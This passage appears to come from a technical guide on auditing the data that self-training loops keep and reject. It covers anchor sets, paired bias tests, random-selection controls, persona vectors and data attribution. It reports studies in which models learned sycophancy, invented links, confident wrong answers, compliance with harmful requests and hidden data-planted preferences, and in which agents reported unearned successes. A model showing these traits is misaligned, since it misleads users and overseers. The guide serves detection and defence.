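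Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a language model that proposed changes to a classifier for forest data. Each of 30 runs lasted 200 rounds and reused 2,000 items. Taking the best-scoring candidate accepted 75 changes that brought no real improvement, almost a fifth of all acceptances. REUSE accepted none, and its final gain in accuracy was nearly the same (7.02 points against 7.04). The false acceptances did little lasting harm, since the reused items overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points. The experiment covers one classification task, so it does not show how much harm such acceptances would do in a language model's training loop.

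A determined search can cause more overfitting. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), an attacker made 8,000 queries against a hidden panel of 200 items. It overfitted the panel in all 20 runs when it could see every score. Rounding the scores, drawing fresh subsamples or releasing a result only once kept the overfitting below the threshold for a successful attack.

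Giving less feedback doesn't have to slow progress. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested AI research agents on eight datasets and found that one-bit feedback worked at least as well as full numerical scores. The agents could still overfit when they had access to the validation data.

Adding random noise to the released scores also makes an anchor last longer. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, note that randomised methods can answer roughly n² adaptive questions from *n* items. They prove that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force errors from a method without randomness after roughly *n* questions. These are rates of growth, so an auditor with 400 items should not assume that 160,000 questions are safe.

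A practical plan is to collect 1,200 items and seal them in three batches of 400. Once results from the first batch have influenced the selector, the training settings or the choice of model, the auditor opens the second. At the changeover, the current model and the frozen starting model each answer both batches. If the current model's lead over the starting model is clearly larger on the old batch than on the new one, scores on the old batch have overstated progress. Comparing leads allows for differences in difficulty between the batches. The old batch can then be used for development.

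*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) follows a stricter rule, freezing each update before drawing a fresh sample to test it. This is the cleanest design, but every test needs new labels. Reusing labels is also a problem when calibrating a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes comparing a judge with expert labels, revising the judge's prompt and repeating the comparison. Once the labels have guided a revision, they no longer provide an independent test.

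### Tasks without an answer key

Essays, summaries and many office tasks have no single correct answer, so people can rate the work instead, without knowing which round produced it or what the selector decided. The auditor should mix rounds in random order and have two people rate some items to see how often they disagree. Zhou cites evidence that people, too, sometimes prefer convincing answers to correct ones, so raters need time and sources to check claims. They may still miss errors outside their expertise.

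Real outcomes are harder to game. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents tuned programs on flight data from 2006. The improvement held up on other flights from that year, but only a third of it remained on flights from 2007. Outcome data arrives late, and other causes can affect it. It is also usually missing for candidates the selector rejected, so an auditor cannot calculate the true-positive rate.

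A real-world trial can provide outcomes sooner. Huang and colleagues used an electric van to compare a driving system from before and after reinforcement learning. They ran the two versions in random order, labelled so that the safety driver couldn't tell which was which. The later version went further into a left curve in all six pairs of drives, which would happen by chance one time in 64. But the driver had to intervene on every one of these drives. Recording only which version did better would not have shown that neither could complete the route.

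Execution tests suit code and other work with a checkable result, but they miss whatever the test writers did not think to check. An evaluator can also inspect the finished work with tools. In one example from *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the first checks of a budget spreadsheet covered only labels and headers, while a revised evaluator read the expense and revenue cells.

The full system solved 37.0% of a set of office tasks, compared with 22.3% for a single attempt and 42.6% for a search guided by the benchmark's own scores. The evaluator sometimes misread the evidence it found. It also used the same underlying model as the agent, so its verdicts could help the agent but not replace an independent audit.

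An auditor can test the selector with little effort by putting work of known quality in its queue, such as sound summaries and copies with one false claim added. If the selector rejects all 20 planted errors, its false-positive rate on errors of that kind could still be as high as 14%. The rate could be higher still on errors the model has learned to write, which are probably more convincing than the auditor's. Including errors that earlier selectors accepted makes the test harder, but it still covers only known kinds of failure.

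### Testing agents at checkpoints

An agent that rewrites its notes or skills can gain one ability while losing another, and a single score at the end may hide this. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,800 sequences of simulated trading tasks, each with five chances to update the agent's notes or skills. They freeze the notes or skills before the first update and after each one, then test a read-only copy on hidden tasks. As a baseline, an agent that never updates follows the same sequence. They also switch off access to the notes to see whether the notes are responsible for any gain.

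Seven of nine methods beat the baseline on hidden tasks similar to those the agent had practised, but only four did when the market information or opponents also changed. Most forgetting occurred in a minority of sequences, so an average could hide severe losses. No method reliably replaced an old rule after the market changed. One method that stored lessons from single episodes adapted best after two new examples but did worst on the similar hidden tasks.

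The agents often wrote updates that would have brought large gains on the hidden tasks, but their selection step failed to choose the best ones. Better selection may therefore help these agents more than generating more candidates. The benchmark covers only trading and five updates per sequence, so it cannot show what happens to an agent's notes over months of use.

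## How to audit the data that were kept and thrown away

A hidden anchor can show that a selector has begun to pass more wrong answers, but to find out what those answers have in common, an auditor has to compare the candidates the loop kept with the ones it threw away.

### Why the kept data are not enough

Suppose 80% of the answers in a training set sound confident. If 80% of all the candidates also sounded confident, the selector accepted confident and hesitant answers at the same rate. If only half of the candidates did, it was four times as likely to accept a confident answer as a hesitant one. An auditor who has only the kept answers cannot tell these two cases apart.

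An auditor who reads only the kept data can be falsely reassured. In the hospital example from Qiao and colleagues, the kept records look right by local standards, but the unusual records that would show what the model is losing have been rejected. As a partial remedy, they propose that several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw data. This slowed the loss of variety in their experiments.

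### What to log

| Record for each candidate | Why |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including special instructions and retrieved notes | To compare candidates for the same prompt and trace habits that began under one instruction |
| The full text of the candidate | To test features that nobody thought of at the time |
| Model version and sampling settings | To regenerate similar candidates and separate changes in the model from changes in the selector |
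| Score, selector version and cut-off | To rerun the decision and examine near misses |
| Decision and reason | To separate rejections by the selector from losses to length limits, duplicates or crashes |
| Correctness, and who or what checked it | To compare candidates that are equally right or equally wrong |
| Later use: training run, number of passes, weight | To trace a trait back to the data that could have taught it |

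Recording which model wrote each answer can help auditors remove data that cause harmful behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined a version of OLMo 2 7B that had learned to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Its preference data contained 378,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers, written by twenty models. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs and retraining cut the harmful responses by 63%, while removing everything from the four worst models cut them by 84%.

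*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) adds two useful items to the record of a screening decision: a fingerprint of the reference data used to set the threshold, and the role of the person who approved it.

Storage is rarely an obstacle, since a million candidates of 1,000 tokens each take roughly 4 gigabytes. If that is too much, a developer can keep a random 5% of the rejected candidates and count each one as 20. Keeping only the highest-scoring ones would bias every comparison.

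### The paired test

The auditor takes pairs of candidates for the same prompt that are both right or both wrong but differ in one feature. For example, one answer might express certainty while the other hedges, or one failed agent run might report success while another reports the failure. A selector that ignores the feature should favour each version equally often.

Suppose an auditor tests 500 pairs for certainty. The selector keeps only the certain version in 290 pairs and only the hesitant version in 170. In the remaining 40 it keeps both or neither, which gives no information about its preference. The certain version therefore wins 63% of the 460 decided pairs. For an indifferent selector, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √460, so the result is

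(290 − 170) / √460 = 5.6 standard errors from even

The preference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and its 95% interval runs from 59% to 67%. If the selector kept both versions in half of the ties, it accepted 310 answers that sounded certain and 190 that sounded hesitant. One round of imitation would then multiply the odds of a certain-sounding answer by 1.63. If the answers started evenly split and the acceptance rates stayed the same, 92% would sound certain after five rounds.

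The auditor should report right and wrong pairs separately, because a preference for certainty among wrong answers teaches the model to be confidently wrong. To test for flattery in the strict sense, the auditor should sample the learner many times on the same prompt and use how often it gives each answer or uses each method as the feature.

Comparing answers to the same prompt rules out differences in topic and difficulty, but not features that tend to occur together. Answers that express certainty may also be shorter or neater, just as the answers with creature words in OpenAI's comparison were probably more playful. If some prompts supply several pairs, the auditor should cluster the standard errors by prompt.

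A cleaner test is to rewrite an answer so that only the feature changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. Because a language model's rewrite also changes other things by accident, they had the model rewrite the altered answer to undo the change, then compared the two rewrites and left out the original. People judged 100 pairs for each feature.

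The auditor needs human ratings as a baseline for any feature that might make an answer better, because a strong preference for that feature is not a fault in itself. Language models acting as judges preferred the version that flattered the user in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. The models tested preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people often did too, and reward models (which score answers for training) disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs.

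A slight skew in the data can accompany a large bias in the trained model. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models trained on these data disagreed with people on more than half of the test pairs for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the reward models had not favoured the feature more than people did. This is a reason to measure a bias before correcting it.

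### Searching through many features

An auditor who tests 200 features at the usual 5% level should expect about ten false alarms from an unbiased selector. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a preference must be about 3.7 standard errors from even to count as significant, and the example easily passes this threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference at this stricter threshold, the auditor needs about 2,000 decided pairs, compared with about 780 for a single test.

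The number of tests has to include features the auditor tried and dropped. Alternatively, the auditor can search half of the prompts freely and test only the few strongest features on the other half.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) automate the search with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. Before training begins, they test which features differ between preferred and rejected answers. An auditor could compare kept and rejected candidates in the same way.

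*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of its own work, reports that the predictions explained 90% of the variation in what the models learned (R² = 0.9). The data were about 260,000 preference pairs. In searching the data, the researchers found that the pairs taught models to add links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics. Models also learned to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions, although general tests for sycophancy had shown almost no change. The researchers could only partly remove either habit.

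### The random-selection control

The paired test measures the selector's preference, but that preference may have little effect on the model. To measure the effect, the auditor trains two copies of the starting model with the same settings and number of steps. One copy learns from the selected data and the other from an equal-sized random sample of all the candidates. The auditor then compares the two models' accuracy on the hidden anchor, their calibration and how strongly they show the suspected trait.

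Both copies go through the same fine-tuning, so side effects of repeated training or truncated sampling should appear in both, and the difference between them comes from selection.

Selected data usually contain more correct answers, which could also change the trait. To separate the two effects, the auditor can train a third copy on data chosen at random but with the same share of correct answers as the selected data. If the trait is still stronger in the copy trained on selected data than in the third copy, the share of correct answers cannot be the reason. In reinforcement learning, where every answer receives a reward, the auditor can instead shuffle the rewards among the answers to each prompt.

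The closest published example concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to a broad set of test questions were then misaligned. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, 12 times for each way of choosing which to remove. Random removal barely changed the rate. Removing the examples they estimated to be most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing those they estimated to be least influential raised it to almost 55%. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

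Most of the extra compute goes to training. If one run takes 10 GPU-hours, training three copies with three random seeds each takes 90, plus the time for testing. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, three seeds per copy give a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference between two copies, which is enough to detect a shift of 5 points but not one of 2. With 12 seeds per copy, the standard error is 0.8 points.

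A smaller model can stand in for the full model in a first check if it acquires the trait from data designed to cause it. A positive result is a reason to test the full model, but a negative result does not show that the data are safe. Paulo and colleagues found that rankings of which examples mattered often differed between models. Correlations between seeds of one model were 0.75 to 0.85, but between different models most were 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. For traits that pass only between models with a shared base, as in subliminal learning, the stand-in must have the same base too.

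### Tools that inspect a dataset

Retraining is too expensive to repeat for every suspicion, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to predict what data will teach.

**Persona vectors.** Anthropic researchers and their collaborators introduced these in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. To screen a training answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the auditor calculates

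projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here *v* is the persona vector, *y′* is the model's own answer to the prompt, and *a* is the model's internal activity for each answer. A positive result predicts that training on *y* will strengthen the trait.

In a self-training loop, *y* and *y′* come from the same model, so the difference should average zero over all candidates. Its average over the kept candidates therefore measures what selection adds. An auditor with a full log can calculate this without generating new answers, by comparing each prompt's kept candidates with all its candidates.

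*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, and a simpler version that leaves out y′ took 57. When the simpler version selected 5% of a collection of real conversations, a model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set. The model trained on the 5% scored 0.8 out of 100 for "evil", compared with 2.3 for the one trained on the full set. But when the harmful data were incorrect mathematics solutions, which look nothing like evil behaviour, the simpler version sometimes failed completely.

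Persona vectors also cover only the traits an auditor chooses. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight of them to compare two sets of texts that taught a model false facts, one of which made it misaligned. The misaligning texts scored higher on sycophancy, dishonesty and manipulativeness for all seven facts, but only the difference in sycophancy was statistically significant for every fact, at 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The misaligning texts tended to score lower on evil and callousness.

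**Data attribution.** These methods estimate which training examples caused a particular output. The best known, influence functions, score a training example z for an output z′ by

influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H is a matrix that describes how the loss curves. The score is high when training on z would make z′ more likely. H is too large to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it. Kowal and colleagues measured 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples, not counting the time to invert H.

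Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether such methods find the right examples. They trained small models with and without sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. The best result was 86%, for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself" it was 30%, while a plain keyword search scored 100%. For facts it was at most 35%, often because the highest-ranked sentences contained only part of the fact, such as Paris or France but not both. They trained each model only once.

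A ranking can also be accurate without being useful for changing a model. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. They used several methods to choose half of the data to remove, then retrained:

| Method of choosing what to remove | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
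|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe (a simple classifier of internal activity) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Removing data at random produced almost three quarters of the fall that influence functions achieved, so an auditor without that control would have given the method far too much credit.

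Rosser and Lee then tried to remove ordinary habits that OLMo 3 7B acquired in fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most habits, removing the 10% or 25% of documents that a method ranked highest worked no better than removing the same number at random. Refusal was the main exception. Most of the habits also appeared after training on coding problems alone, which suggests that fine-tuning brought out behaviour the model had already learned. These tests replaced the full training with a shorter run on 1% of the data, and the resulting models' answers were usable only about half the time.

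In Goodfire's case, where preference training had clearly introduced the behaviour, a probe reduced it more than a gradient method or a language-model judge did when each removed 30,000 pairs. The probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of deleting or reweighting examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that because methods can disagree, someone could pick whichever one supports the conclusion they want. An auditor should choose the method in advance and confirm its result by retraining.

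**Detecting synthetic text.** Every candidate in a self-training loop is synthetic, so a detector cannot show whether the selection favoured what the model already believes. It is useful for checking data that people were supposed to write, such as a purchased set of trusted answers.

SynthSentry looks for machine-generated text by measuring how varied the words are, how scarce rare phrases are, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability. In tests with only 12 documents of each kind, it ranked a generated document as more suspect than a human one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the generator. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean samples, it flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopaedic ones. Setting the threshold on a separate sample reduced this to about 4%. In a small pruning test, removing too much suspect text also deleted real facts.

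### What an audit can miss

If nobody logged the rejected candidates, an auditor can sometimes recreate the process by sampling the saved model again and running the saved selector on its answers. The new candidates will differ from the lost ones but should have similar acceptance rates. This does not work if the selector was a commercial model that has since changed.

Because no list of features is complete, Goodfire tried to find unknown problems by grouping training pairs by the changes in the model's answers that they resembled. From these groups, Goodfire found that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests, but it does not claim that this method alone would have found the link with formatting instructions.

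Data are hardest to audit when their content does not reveal their effect. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied harmless-looking texts that make a model prefer, for example, pandas or Ronald Reagan. Keyword searches and a language-model judge detected none of these biases. To predict the effect of training, they averaged the model's internal activity over the dataset and added the result to its activity while it answered test questions. This method predicted that Qwen3-14B would name pandas 25.8% of the time after training, close to the actual 30.0%. For Reagan it predicted 22.0%, but the actual rate was 98.4%. For New York it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. These predictions are also the best from a range of settings, and an auditor would not know in advance which setting to trust.

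Even the random-selection control can miss such an effect, because if all the candidates carry the same hidden signal, both copies will learn it and there will be no difference between them. The auditor should also compare both copies with the starting model and with a copy trained on similar data from an unrelated model.

### Which test to run next

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
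| Pass rate rises while accuracy on the anchor stays flat | The selector accepts more wrong answers | Have a frozen judge score the new answers, then run paired tests on wrong answers |
| Answers sound more certain each round | The selector prefers certainty, or training sharpens the model without it | Paired test for certainty, then the random-selection control |
| The copy trained on random candidates also becomes overconfident | Repeated training or truncated sampling | Retrain with one pass over untruncated samples |
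| Average accuracy holds but one topic gets worse | The selector shares the model's misconception | Compare acceptance of right and wrong answers within that topic |
| Correct but unusual methods disappear | The selector prefers familiar solutions | Pair common and rare methods among correct answers |
| An agent reports more successes without better outcomes | The selector trusts the agent's own report | Pair failed runs that do and don't claim success |
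| A verbal habit spreads to every setting | A reward or instruction from one setting | Trace the habit by prompt and model version, then rescore answers with the word replaced |
| Refusals decline after harmless practice | Narrow training data, or selection against refusals | Train a copy for as long on similar tasks written by people, and check whether the selector rejects refusals |
| A trait appears although the kept text looks clean | A hidden signal, or behaviour that any fine-tuning brings out | Train copies on similar data from an unrelated model and on unrelated tasks |
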